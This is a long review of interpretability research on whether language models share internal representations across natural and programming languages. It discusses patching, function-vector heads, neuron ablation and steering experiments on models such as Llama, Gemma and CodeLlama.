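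The patching and feature experiments are strong evidence that models use representations shared between languages. The lens and steering results are good evidence that English has a privileged role in many models, especially those trained mostly on English. There is only weak evidence for the stronger claim that models literally translate into English and back.

### Concepts that languages divide differently

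A harder test would use distinctions that English doesn't make. Spanish uses "saber" for knowing a fact and "conocer" for knowing a person, and German has a similar contrast between "wissen" and "kennen". English uses "know" for both. If a model converted meaning into English words first, a state copied from "conocer" should lose the distinction and sometimes produce "wissen" in a German prompt. If it reliably produced "kennen", the shared state would have to contain a distinction that "know" doesn't express.

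The main patching studies can't answer this question because they tested only nouns. Even the broader set that Körner and colleagues used contains concepts for which translators could find a word in every language, and those concepts are the most likely to have a shared representation.

Dumas and colleagues left out words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. A model might store this meaning as a single concept that only German has a word for, or as a combination of shared concepts such as FOREST and SOLITUDE. It might also keep part of the meaning in a form specific to German. Averaging over languages can't test that last possibility, because there may be no equivalent words to average.

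## How does the model choose the language it writes the meaning in?

If a model represents the concept BOOK in much the same way whichever language it read the word in, the concept alone doesn't determine which word to write. "Libro", "livre" and 书 would all be correct. The model also has to get the language from another part of the prompt, such as an instruction or worked examples. Patching experiments suggest that partly different components supply the concept and the language, and that the model can determine one before the other.

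### Language first, then concept

Dumas and colleagues found this in the experiment that led to their averaging test. The source prompt asked Llama-2-7b for the Italian for a German word, such as "Buch", and the target prompt asked for the Chinese for a French word, such as "citron". They patched the state at the last token, where the model is about to answer, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of concepts, the favoured answer depended on the layer:

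| Layer patched | Answer favoured | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | LEMON, from the target prompt | Chinese, from the target prompt |
| 12 to about 16 | limone | LEMON, from the target prompt | Italian, from the source prompt |
| About 17 to 31 | libro | BOOK, from the source prompt | Italian, from the source prompt |

"Limone" isn't the correct answer to either prompt. The word to translate in the source prompt doesn't mean "lemon", and the target prompt contains no Italian. The model must have combined the choice of Italian in the patched state with the concept LEMON, which later layers read from "citron". The source state therefore already contains the choice of Italian by layer 12, and the later layers of the target run don't change it back to Chinese, although the Chinese examples are still in the prompt. Those layers still fetch the concept until about layer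 17, when the patched state determines both the language and the concept.

BOOK may also have been present at layer 12, and later heads may have written LEMON over it. To check, Dumas and colleagues put the source states into a prompt that only repeats words, such as "king king" and "hello hello", so that no other concept competed with BOOK. The model produced "libro" only with states from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the concept does arrive later.

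Before layer 12, the last token's state seems to contain little more than the information that an answer comes next. The researchers tried source prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, so there was no task to infer. Patching from these prompts did no harm up to layer 11. When they removed the examples, the correct answer became less likely from layer 4 onwards, presumably because the prompt no longer showed that the final quotation mark was the start of an answer.

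The two steps are less distinct in other models. After the patch, "limone" was less likely in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B than in Llama-2-7b, so the layers that determine the language probably overlap more with those that determine the concept.

### A different order for facts

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite order when models complete statements such as "Paris is the capital of". To answer, a model needs the subject (Paris), the relation (being the capital of a country) and the language of the answer. The researchers took the state at the last token of an English prompt and put it into a prompt in another language.

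In XGLM and EuroLLM, multilingual models with 7.5 and 9 billion parameters, the last token's state first contained only the relation. In later layers it also contained the output language, and the model then applied both to the subject in the target prompt. The experiment included only facts that the model completed correctly, so the results describe successful recall. It also left out languages with too few correct answers, such as Japanese, Hebrew and Persian.

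I think the findings differ less than both research teams suggest by calling them opposite. The closest counterpart of BOOK, the translated concept, is the answer, FRANCE, rather than the relation, and the model settles each of these last in its task. The relation determines what the model should do with "Paris", just as the examples in a translation prompt determine what it should do with "Buch". A translation prompt has no separate relation that the model could settle before the language.

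The tasks also differ in their prompts. A translation prompt mixes two languages and uses examples to show which one comes next, whereas a factual prompt is in one language and the model only has to continue in it. XGLM and EuroLLM also learnt from a more even mix of languages than Llama 2. Running both tasks on the same model would show whether the task or the training makes the difference.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes that in factual recall, the content comes before the final choice of language. In this hypothesised account, a model retrieves the answer through a mechanism centred on English, and late layers convert it into the language of the prompt.

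### Heads that carry the task

The output language depends on information earlier in the prompt, which attention heads must bring to the last token. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) found heads that carry information about many kinds of task.

Their method starts with prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. The researchers record each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, which hides the task, and replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If the correct answer becomes more likely, that head probably carries information about the task:

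```text
function vector score = average of [ P(correct answer with patch)
                                   − P(correct answer without patch) ]
```

Both probabilities come from the shuffled prompts, and the average covers many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs for that task. Adding this vector when the model runs on a prompt without examples can make it perform the task, such as giving the antonym of a new word. The vector can't contain the answer for that word, because the averages come from prompts about other words.

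In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt argue that function vector heads, rather than token induction heads, are mainly responsible for models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. If so, function vector heads are probably also important for working out from five examples that the next answer should be in Chinese.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the top function vector heads from one translation prompt into another. When they patched from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, Llama-2-7b translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Patching concept induction heads had instead changed the concept and kept the language.

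Patching the top function vector heads from Spanish-to-Italian into Japanese-to-Chinese translation didn't switch the output to Italian. But Dumas and colleagues had switched the same model from Chinese to Italian by patching the whole state, so the state must contain information the model can use to choose Italian that those heads don't supply by themselves. Other heads or MLPs may contribute to it, or English may be easier to trigger than Italian.

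The contrast between the two kinds of head is also not entirely clear-cut, because patching concept heads worked least well on the pair of prompts where patching function vector heads worked. The evidence would be stronger if, on the same pair of prompts, patching one group of heads changed only the language and patching the other changed only the concept.

Ablation doesn't distinguish the two groups either, since removing either group harms the word-list tasks that token induction can't solve. In both Llama models, the same head ranks first in both groups. But across all heads, the two scores are only weakly correlated in each of the four models, so a head that ranks first in both is unusual.

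A single head could both copy the concept and signal the language or task, because the two scores measure different parts of its output. The function vector score uses an average over many prompts, which mostly removes information about individual words. The concept copying score uses the output for one particular word. One could test this by splitting the head's output into its average for a task and the remainder, then patching each part separately. Patching the average should change the language or task, and patching the remainder should change the concept.

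### From words to sentences

*Translation Heads* applies similar methods to whole sentences. The researchers studied eleven models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their fullest results are for Gemma-3-12B, which they tested on translation in 20 directions, to and from English for ten other languages, including Chinese, French, Swahili and Wolof.

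The researchers corrupted the examples in a translation prompt in two ways. To hide the output language, they replaced each example's translation with a correct one in a random other language. To hide the task of preserving meaning, they kept the right language but used unrelated sentences. In these corrupted prompts, they replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the correct next token became. They call the heads that restore the correct token when the output language is hidden "language heads", and those that restore it when the task is hidden "translation heads".

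Only five to ten heads stood out in either test, and these were mostly the same across directions. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads had about 23% of their heads in common. This is a Jaccard index of 0.13, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The two groups are mostly separate, but they overlap more than random lists of the same size, which would share only about 5%.

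The researchers next gave Gemma sentences with no instructions or examples, and added the average outputs of the top 1% of each group as it wrote. The translations scored 34.9 BLEU on average, compared with 37.5 for ordinary prompts with five examples. Adding the outputs of only one group gave much worse translations.

In the paper's five English-to-French examples, the division between translation heads and language heads isn't clean. With only the translation heads' vectors, Gemma kept the meaning each time but wrote French twice, Chinese twice and Spanish once. With only the language heads' vectors, it always wrote French. Two answers were just "Vrai" ("true"), but the other three were full translations, so pushing the model towards French can evidently be enough to make it translate.

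The effects of ablation depended on the direction of translation. When Gemma translated from English, removing the top 1% of language heads made its scores collapse. Removing translation heads caused a more gradual decline, and the model often repeated the source sentence. It may default to copying verbatim when it no longer has a strong signal to translate.

When Gemma translated into English, it kept writing English whether the researchers removed the language heads or the translation heads, though removing the translation heads did more damage. Removing the same number of random heads did not produce these effects. The researchers suggest that English is the model's default, so it depends on language heads mainly when it writes another language. This could also explain why patching function vector heads switched Llama's output to English but not to Italian.

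The vectors support the split between language heads and translation heads. Under the logit lens, the top language head's vector for Portuguese favours words such as "Brazilian" and "São", while its vector for Swahili favours "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The top translation head's vectors favour unrelated tokens in many languages and scripts. Translation vectors taken from one translation direction also work about as well in another, except in some directions involving Wolof, which the model handles poorly.

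Each of these translation vectors is an average over many sentences, so it can't contain the meaning of the sentence being translated. It is closer to an instruction to preserve the meaning. The content still has to come from the sentence itself, perhaps partly through the same heads' ordinary outputs. A translated copy therefore seems to need the content, the choice of language and a signal to translate.

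### English first, other languages later

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied when language and content become available in three base models: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. They took the state at the last token of the successful prompt and patched it into the failing prompt at one layer, only for the first generation step.

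The patched state might help because it contains the sentence's content or because it contains a general signal, such as "write English". To tell these apart, Qian and Scherrer also patched in a state from a different sentence and an average state from all the successful prompts. In another test, they added the average difference between successful and failing states to the original state instead of replacing it. Only the state from the matching sentence could supply the right content.

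In six pairs of translation directions, the successful translation was into English and the failing one was into another language. Qian and Scherrer compared Gemma's patched outputs with the correct English translations using chrF++, which measures character and word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100. Patching in the state from the matching sentence raised the score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 points at layer 16. Patching in the state from a different sentence raised it by almost the same amounts, 7.8 and 28.5 points.

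The model translated the sentence in its own prompt into English rather than copying the other sentence. This is good evidence that the choice of English can move from one run to another without the other sentence's content.

The content appeared one layer later. In seven other pairs, both translations were into the same language, so a change of language couldn't explain a better score. Patching Gemma at layer 17 with the matching sentence improved the score by 1.8 points, while patching with a different sentence lowered it by 2.4. The difference between the two was about 4 points (4.4 in the paired comparison), up from 0.4 at layer 16. The gain is small, probably because one state at the start of the answer can't hold much of a sentence.

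The researchers found the same order in a reading test with four possible answers, labeled A to D. They chose questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Patching with the matching question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the controls stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence about meaning than it seems, because the patch may have transferred only the letter of the answer.

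The third change, to a particular language other than English, came much later in all three models:

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Other output language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 34 layers | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 layers | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

The switch to English and the appearance of the content come in a consistent order, but the two stages are not sharply separate in every model. They are only one layer apart. In Llama, the switch to English builds up gradually from layer 10 to layer 13, and the source sentence also makes a small difference at the layer where English appears.

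The evidence for the late stage is weaker because most of the patches failed. In Gemma, 68 to 94% of outputs switched to English in the six pairs where English was the successful language. Only 44% switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The patch changes one position at one layer, and the model can still read the examples in the original language as it writes the rest. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that a failed patch doesn't show that the signal is absent.

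The logit lens gives some support for the late change. When Gemma translates from English into Russian, the lens assigns Cyrillic tokens at most about 10% of the probability until layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. But the lens can favour English even when a state isn't specifically English, so these figures don't establish when the model chooses Russian.

Qian and Scherrer also tested at which layer the content starts to matter. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state into a limited number of active features, and removed the features specific to individual sentences from the successful state before patching it into Gemma. This raised the score for switching to English by 4.6 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.6 points at layer 17 and by 18.5 at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of random features did more damage at each of these layers, so the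 result depends on which information they removed.

The same method didn't find a small set of features that controls the switch to English. Adding the average difference between successful and failing states did switch the output to English, so the switch behaves like a single direction in the residual stream. But adding or removing three to seven features associated with the languages produced English in at most 5% of outputs, compared with 76 to 97% after the successful patches. The output language can therefore change clearly without a clear "English feature". The autoencoders for Qwen and Llama reconstructed the states too poorly to test this as reliably.

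Qian and Scherrer's results support the separation of language from content, but not one fixed order for every language. They also suggest another reading of the experiment by Dumas and colleagues, who used Italian for the source answer and Chinese for the target answer in every model. Qian and Scherrer class English and other widely used Latin-script languages as early defaults, although their evidence beyond English comes from one pair that includes German. If Italian is also an early default, the patch may have changed the language before the concept because Italian was easier to trigger than Chinese. Swapping the prompts would test this. If the default matters, a patch towards Chinese should change the language only after it changes the concept, or not change the language at all.

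## Do different programming languages share representations inside a model?

Two programs in different languages can do exactly the same thing, which makes code look like a good place to search for shared representations. But such programs also tend to look alike. Here is a loop that adds up prices, first in Java and then in Python:

```java
int total = 0;
for (int price : prices) {
    total += price;
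}
```

```python
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total += price
```

Two loops that add up prices in different programming languages can share most of their text, including `total`, `0`, `for`, `price`, `prices` and `+=`. If a model has similar internal states for the two loops, the reason may be that they do the same thing, or only that they share this text. Many programmers also write names and comments in English whichever programming language they use, which adds to the overlap. The words "Buch" and "libro", which both mean "book", have no such overlap, so if a model treats them alike, it is probably because of their meaning.

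Similarity is therefore weak evidence of a shared representation. Ablation can show that a model needs the same components for several languages, but not what information those components carry. The most convincing test is to take an internal state or vector from one language and use it in another, because this helps only if the model can use that state or vector in the second language.

### Keywords in the middle layers

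In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as the models translated code. They took 581 snippets from the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks, each available in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python, which gave 42 translation directions. Each prompt contained four snippets with their translations and a fifth to translate. The researchers fed in the correct translation token by token, so that an early mistake couldn't affect later tokens. At every layer, they checked the ten most likely tokens against a list of English words and the keywords of 22 programming languages.

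The listed words had almost no probability in the first half of the layers. From about layer 15 of 32, their probability rose sharply and for a while exceeded that of the correct token. English words were the most prominent, followed by the keywords of all the programming languages combined. Among individual programming languages, the output language came first, followed by C++ and C#, while the input language had less influence.

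One example suggests that a model can represent the meaning of part of a program separately from its syntax. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots, the lens showed words such as "range" and "until" in the middle layers, although neither is a keyword in Java or Rust.

The overall ranking is harder to interpret. `for`, `while` and `return` are English words as well as keywords, and an English dictionary is far longer than any keyword list, so more tokens will match it. C++ and C# have some of the longest keyword lists, which may be why they rank above other languages. Many of the correct tokens are variable names, numbers or symbols, most of which aren't on any of the lists. The lens can also favour English when the state itself isn't English, as it can in translation between natural languages. These readings don't show that the model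 translates Java into English before writing Python.

### How similar are the whole programs?

Kargaran and colleagues also compared the models' states for whole snippets. Their alignment score for two languages is the share of snippets that a model places closest to their own translations:

```text
alignment(A, B) = share of snippets whose versions in A and B are more similar
                  to each other than either is to any other snippet
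                  in the other language
```

C# aligned best with the other languages overall, but only slightly better than Java and the rest of the C family did. Python and PHP each aligned most closely with JavaScript. Alignment scores averaged about 0.9 just before the final layer.

The versions on GeeksforGeeks use the same variable names and mostly the same comments, so a program that ignored the code and counted shared words might also match many of the snippets.

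Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, averaged a model's states over all the tokens of a program and measured how closely the averages for two solutions to the same problem pointed in the same direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, solutions in different languages were most similar in about layers 8 to 15. A probe that identified the grammatical role of each token, such as part of a loop, did worst at around layer 9. Yin and colleagues call this region the "concept layers", and found a similar one in layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model trained for code.

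In the same Llama model, the alignment scores instead kept rising almost to the last layer. Both results can be right, because an alignment score depends only on which snippet is closest. It can rise while matching programs become less similar, as long as unrelated programs move apart faster. The measure that Yin and colleagues used includes only matching programs, so even a layer that gave every program nearly the same vector would score highly.

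### Taking the names away

Renaming variables removes some of the shared text. Yin and colleagues replaced the variable names in each program with random strings, kept only the programs that still passed their tests, and compared each one with its original. The similarity was again highest in the middle layers. But both versions were in the same language, so everything except the names still matched. They kept the original names when they compared programs across languages. A better test would be to rename the variables in only the Java version and compare it with the Python version.

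In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied single variables, using eleven roles from the psychology of programming. In the loops above, `total` is a "gatherer", which accumulates values. A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, such as the lowest price. The researchers trained probes on five models to recognise these roles, and measured how often a probe ranked a variable with the role above one without it, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

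Giving the variables neutral names lowered the probes' scores by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%. The score of a classifier that saw only the variable's name fell from 60% to 49%. The probes evidently used more than that name. They could still benefit from the other names and the comments, which were unchanged. A classifier that saw only the text of the preceding code scored 72%.

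The probes were trained on several languages at once, so their scores don't show that the languages share a representation. For variables that step through a predictable sequence, the score was 97% in Python but only 68% in JavaScript. Vasson and colleagues also tried to change the roles of variables in generated code by adding or removing directions in the model's states. They often succeeded, but the code usually failed its tests. Role changes that left the code working were not clearly more common than with random directions.

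Other experiments show how strongly the names in code can affect a model's answers. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same programs with ordinary names, with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and with names from an unrelated program. The models had to summarise the code, complete it, search for it or match it with a description. They generally did worse with placeholders and worse still with misleading names, and their answers often shifted towards what the misleading names suggested. Neither special prompts nor fine-tuning removed the effect. It was smaller when models had to infer a variable's type and the nearby code made the answer clear. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may rely less on names.

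Misleading comments and function names had a similar effect on the four models that Abdelsalam and colleagues studied. When they contradicted the code, the models' accuracy at predicting a program's output fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points. In the worst case, 49% of the answers matched the misleading text instead of the code. These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary code, because the researchers chose functions for which the conflict affected at least one of the models.

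So a model's state for a program can reflect what the names in its code suggest as well as what the code does. Two programs that use the same names might have similar representations in a model even if they behave differently.

### Removing the neurons for one language

Kargaran and colleagues also looked for neurons, the individual units of the MLPs, that respond to particular languages. They ran both models on English text and on code in eleven languages: the seven from GeeksforGeeks, plus Go, HTML, Ruby and Rust. They calculated how often each neuron was active in each language and selected those active mainly in one or two. They then set these neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language.

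In Llama 3.1, removing a language's neurons usually hurt performance on that language most, and the gap between it and other languages generally widened as the researchers removed more neurons. This effect was less clear for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. C# and Java also aligned best with the other languages, so Kargaran and colleagues suggest that they share more of their neurons with them. That explanation doesn't fit HTML, for which the effect may be less clear because HTML files often contain English text and JavaScript.

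In CodeLlama, only English separated clearly. The researchers suspect that programming languages share so many neurons in this model because it was later trained mostly on code, but they didn't test this on other models.

Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model determines the next token. That would fit a model that shares much of its processing between languages and handles language-specific details late.

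The method does not find neurons that a model needs for writing working programs, though. Yin and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 and tested the model on programming problems. Removing the "Java neurons" slightly increased the share of Java problems it solved, from 49.4% to 51.5%. Removing the "Python neurons" hurt JavaScript much more than Python.

Yin and colleagues therefore chose neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions as well as their activity. To count as specific to a language, a neuron had to score at least 1.5 times as high for that language as for any other. Removing these neurons from Llama 3.1 had much larger effects:

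| Neurons removed | Number | Problems solved in that language, before → after | After removing as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6% → 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4% → 27.4% | 51.2% |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3% → 7.9% | 37.8% |
| Go | 315 | 34.8% → 4.3% | 32.9% |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9% → 23.2% | 40.2% |

Go was the most separate language. Removing its 315 neurons left the model hardly able to write Go, but didn't change its Java and barely changed its Python. Python was much less separate, since removing its neurons also cut JavaScript performance from 40.9% to 9.2%. In Qwen2.5-Coder, removing the Python neurons barely affected JavaScript, so the overlap depends on the model as well as the languages.

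Another group, less than 1% of Llama's neurons, scored highly for every language. Without these neurons, the model solved no problems in any of the five languages, whereas it still solved 8% to 21%, depending on the language, when the same number of random neurons were removed. The group might represent what a program does, but it might also be necessary for producing any sensible text.

### The same sum in symbols, words and Python

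Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and moved activations between these formats. For each format, they ranked MLP neurons by importance at the last token, from layer 16 onwards in Llama-3-8B, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. Removing these shared neurons damaged arithmetic in every format, while removing random ones had little effect.

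The researchers then found calculations that a model got right in Python but wrong in symbols. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the Python run into the symbolic one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Results for division were less consistent. Copying from word problems worked about as well or better, and copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

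Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit in each format and fails when that circuit is in the wrong state. But the patch may have delivered the finished answer, since it covered every layer from 16 on and a probe could read the answer from the last token by layer 19. When the researchers classified the shared neurons for addition, nearly four in five labels were about the result, not the numbers being added.

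If the patch carried the answer, the experiment shows that late layers can use a number in the same way whether it came from Python or from symbols. The shared representation would then be of a number rather than a program. Copying from a Python run with different numbers would help to test this, because if the model then wrote the answer to the Python calculation, the patch must have carried that answer. The researchers included mismatched runs in their design, but their main results cover only matching runs and random neurons.

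The earlier steps may differ between formats. Naganna and colleagues cite a study in which the attention connections that bring the numbers to the last token in simple arithmetic were not enough for word problems or code.

### Correcting types across languages

Lucchetti and Guha (2024) tested this with Python and TypeScript in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. Both languages let programmers state a variable's type, such as text or a number, without requiring it. The researchers started with real programs for which StarCoderBase, an open-weight code model, predicted the right type. They then edited each program, without changing its behaviour, until the model predicted the wrong type. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to change the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model had made up.

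They calculated a steering vector from many such pairs, using the state at the last token before the answer:

```text
v = average of [ state(original program) − state(edited program) ]
```

Then they added the vector while the model processed other edited programs, all of which it had got wrong. The table shows how many types the version with one billion parameters now predicted correctly:

| Edit | Tested on | Vector from the same language | Vector from the other language | Random vector |
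|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | Python | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Types renamed | TypeScript | 75% | 77% | 11% |
| Variables renamed | Python | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| Variables renamed | TypeScript | 29% | 20% | 26% |
| All kinds of edit | Python | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| All kinds of edit | TypeScript | 51% | 34% | 11% |

For renamed types, a vector from the other language worked almost as well as one from the same language, or slightly better. When all kinds of edits were combined, the vectors transferred only partially. For renamed variables, there was little to transfer, and the Python vector did worse on TypeScript than a random one.

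Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has learned a way to predict types that works across languages. But the steering vector, like a function vector, is an average over many prompts, so the model still has to infer the type from the program. The transfer is therefore better evidence that the languages share a representation of the task than that they share representations of what programs do.

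The vector may simply capture traces that the edits leave in the model's states, such as a reaction to odd names. The researchers made the same kinds of edit in both languages, so these traces could be similar, and subtracting them would help in either language. One could check this by making different kinds of edit in each language before testing for transfer.

### Choosing the language and library

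In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) tried to change which programming language a model writes. They steered each model at one layer, using the difference between its average states for Python and C++ prompts. They did the same for four pairs of libraries, such as NumPy and CuPy, which both handle numerical arrays.

When a prompt named no language, the three models tested usually wrote Python. Adding the vectors shifted the output strongly towards the chosen language or library, and in CodeGemma-7B the shift was often almost complete. The vectors often worked even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other option. Common choices were easier to produce than rare ones such as CuPy, much as English was easier to trigger than other languages in some translation experiments. When the researchers made a vector too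 strong, the model repeated itself or left the code unfinished.

Another language model judged whether each output used the chosen language or library, but not whether the code was correct. The experiment therefore shows that a simple change to a model's internal state can switch the language, but not that the new program still does what the prompt asked. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen and colleagues (2026) go further by steering a program's function separately from its language and implementation strategy.

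## Can a model copy what a program does without copying its text?

Python programmers often replace a loop that builds a list with a single line called a list comprehension. Feucht and colleagues found a damaged model doing the same. They put a short loop in a prompt twice, as they had done with the sentence from *Pale Fire*. With clearer variable names, the loop looked like this:

```python
kept = []
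for pos in range(len(items)):
    if pos % 2 == 0:
        kept.append(items[pos])
```

It collects the entries of `items` at even positions, counting from 0. Llama-3-8b repeated it exactly when intact. With its top 32 token induction heads removed, it wrote this, with the names changed in the same way:

```python
kept = [items[pos] for pos in range(len(items)) if pos % 2 == 0]
```

If `items` is `[10, 20, 30, 40, 50]`, both versions keep the numbers at positions 0, 2 and 4, so `kept` becomes `[10, 30, 50]`. They produce the same result as each other for any other list too. The only difference is that the loop leaves behind a variable `pos`, as the loop over prices left behind `price`.

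The new version keeps much of the original text. The model copied `for pos in range(len(items))` and `if pos % 2 == 0` except for the colons, so its remaining heads could evidently still copy short runs of tokens. But it also moved `items[pos]` to the front and dropped the call to `append`, which copying token by token wouldn't do.

The other three models did worse. Llama-2-7b also wrote a list comprehension, but it was for a list of lists, so it stops with an error on the numbers above. OLMo-2-7b repeated the loop without the line `kept = []`, so running it after the original would add the same items again. Pythia-6.9b wrote a line that appends the list to itself. Feucht and colleagues count only Llama-3-8b's version as equivalent to the original. With one snippet and one printed output per model, the result is suggestive but doesn't establish a success rate.

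Christensen and colleagues designed a stronger test that uses many programs and stops the model from reading the original while it writes.

### What the end of a prompt can hold

Their prompts have two parts. The first describes the program, and the second is a suffix about the format of the answer, which is the same in every prompt. A simplified version looks like this:

```text
description:  a function in Python that adds up the digits of a number
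suffix:       Return only the code.
output:       def solve(n): ...
```

As the model reads the suffix, its attention heads can bring in information from the description. The keys and values stored at the suffix tokens, called the suffix state, may then represent the task even though the suffix's wording doesn't refer to it.

To test what the suffix state contains, the researchers let the model read the whole prompt and then block attention to the words that name the function or the language. The model can still attend to the suffix, whose keys and values it calculated while those words were visible. If it then writes the right program, the suffix state must have contained information about the task.

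Christensen and colleagues gave this test to 26 open-weight models. Each model had to write 310 programs, covering 31 functions in ten languages, and every program had to give the right answer for six inputs. The easiest function adds up a number's digits, and one of the hardest counts the ways to write a number as a sum of distinct Fibonacci numbers. Three functions follow invented rules, so no model could rely on memory for all 31. The models that wrote the best code generally also did best without the description.

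Mistral-Small-3.2 is an exception, because its code became much worse when the researchers hid the description. It may keep the information at the description's own tokens or at tokens it has already written. So a model that fails this test may still represent what a program does.

Passing the test is harder to interpret for Qwen3.6-27B, a model from Alibaba, because some of its layers have a recurrent memory that carries information from token to token without attention. Blocking attention doesn't erase the information about the description stored in this memory.

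A longer suffix can hold more. The researchers asked Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, for a Python program that computes a digit sum, and added up to ten instructions, such as to use recursion, write a comment or give a variable a certain name. The more instructions they added, the longer the suffix had to be for the model to write a valid program without the description.

The suffix state was less likely to retain instructions that mattered little to the computation, but Gemma followed all the instructions when the description was visible. Gemma therefore seems to store mainly what the program should compute, and to get details of how the program's text should look from the description itself.

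### Hiding an example program

The masking test mostly measures how well a model follows instructions, because the model works from an English description rather than a program. To test copying, Christensen and colleagues replaced the description with an example program and used the 39-token suffix to instruct the model to write the same function with the same algorithm.

They tried four algorithms in ten languages, 40 cases in all, and asked for each new program in the example's own language. They ran each case with the example visible, with the example hidden after the model had read the suffix, and with the suffix state moved into a prompt that had no example. For each run, they checked whether the output was identical to the example and whether it passed its tests:

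| Model | Visible: identical | Visible: correct | Hidden: identical | Hidden: correct | State moved: identical | State moved: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 | 40 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 35 | 40 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40 | 40 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| RWKV-7 13B | 35 | 40 | – | – | 35 | 40 |

Gemma-4-31B reproduced a visible example word for word in 39 of 40 cases. It never did so when the example was hidden, but 31 of its 40 programs were still correct.

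We would expect this if token induction heads normally do the copying. Once the example is hidden, these heads have no text to match, and the model has to write the program from the information in the suffix state. For instance, if the example used a loop to count the distinct digits in a number, the model might write `len(set(str(n)))`.

This is much better evidence of copying by meaning than the list comprehension, because the model couldn't read any of the original text while writing, and the researchers ran the programs it wrote. But the table doesn't show how different the new programs were. A program with one renamed variable counts as different from the example, and so does a program that doesn't work, as happened in more than half of Qwen's hidden cases.

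RWKV-7 doesn't fit the pattern. It is a recurrent network that carries what it has read in a fixed-size state and never attends to earlier tokens. The researchers couldn't hide the example from it, so they moved its state from a prompt with the example to one without it. RWKV-7 then reproduced the example word for word in 35 of 40 cases, as often as when the example was in its own prompt.

So an internal state can preserve a program's text as well as its function. The Gemma models can normally look up the text again, which may be why their suffix state omits it. RWKV-7 can't look back, so its state must keep anything it might need later. A correct program written from a transferred state therefore isn't enough to show that the state is abstract. The program's text must also differ from the original, or the model must be able to use the state in another language.

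### Changing the function, language or strategy alone

If the suffix state represents a program's function separately from its language, researchers should be able to change one and keep the other. Christensen and colleagues propose that the state is roughly a sum, in which the implementation strategy, here a loop or recursion, has its own term:

```text
Z(function, language, strategy) ≈ Z0 + Z_F(function) + Z_L(language) + Z_S(strategy)
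```

*Z0* is what all the states have in common. This is the same idea as storing "Buch" as z(BOOK) + z(German), applied to programs.

Suppose the prompt describes a Python function that adds up a number's digits, and the researchers want the model to multiply them instead. They calculate an edit from the average states for both functions in the nine other languages:

```text
Δ = average over nine languages of [ Z(product, language) − Z(sum, language) ]
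  ≈ Z_F(product) − Z_F(sum)
```

Within each language, the two states have the same *Z0*, the same language term and the same strategy term, so subtraction removes these. Adding what is left to the Python state replaces one function with the other:

```text
Z(sum, Python) + Δ ≈ Z0 + Z_L(Python) + Z_S + Z_F(product)
                   ≈ Z(product, Python)
```

Because the average leaves out Python, the edit can work only if the model represents the difference between a sum and a product in much the same way in Python as in the other languages. An edit calculated from Python states wouldn't test this, because adding Z(product, Python) − Z(sum, Python) to Z(sum, Python) always gives the right state, Z(product, Python), however the model stores its programs.

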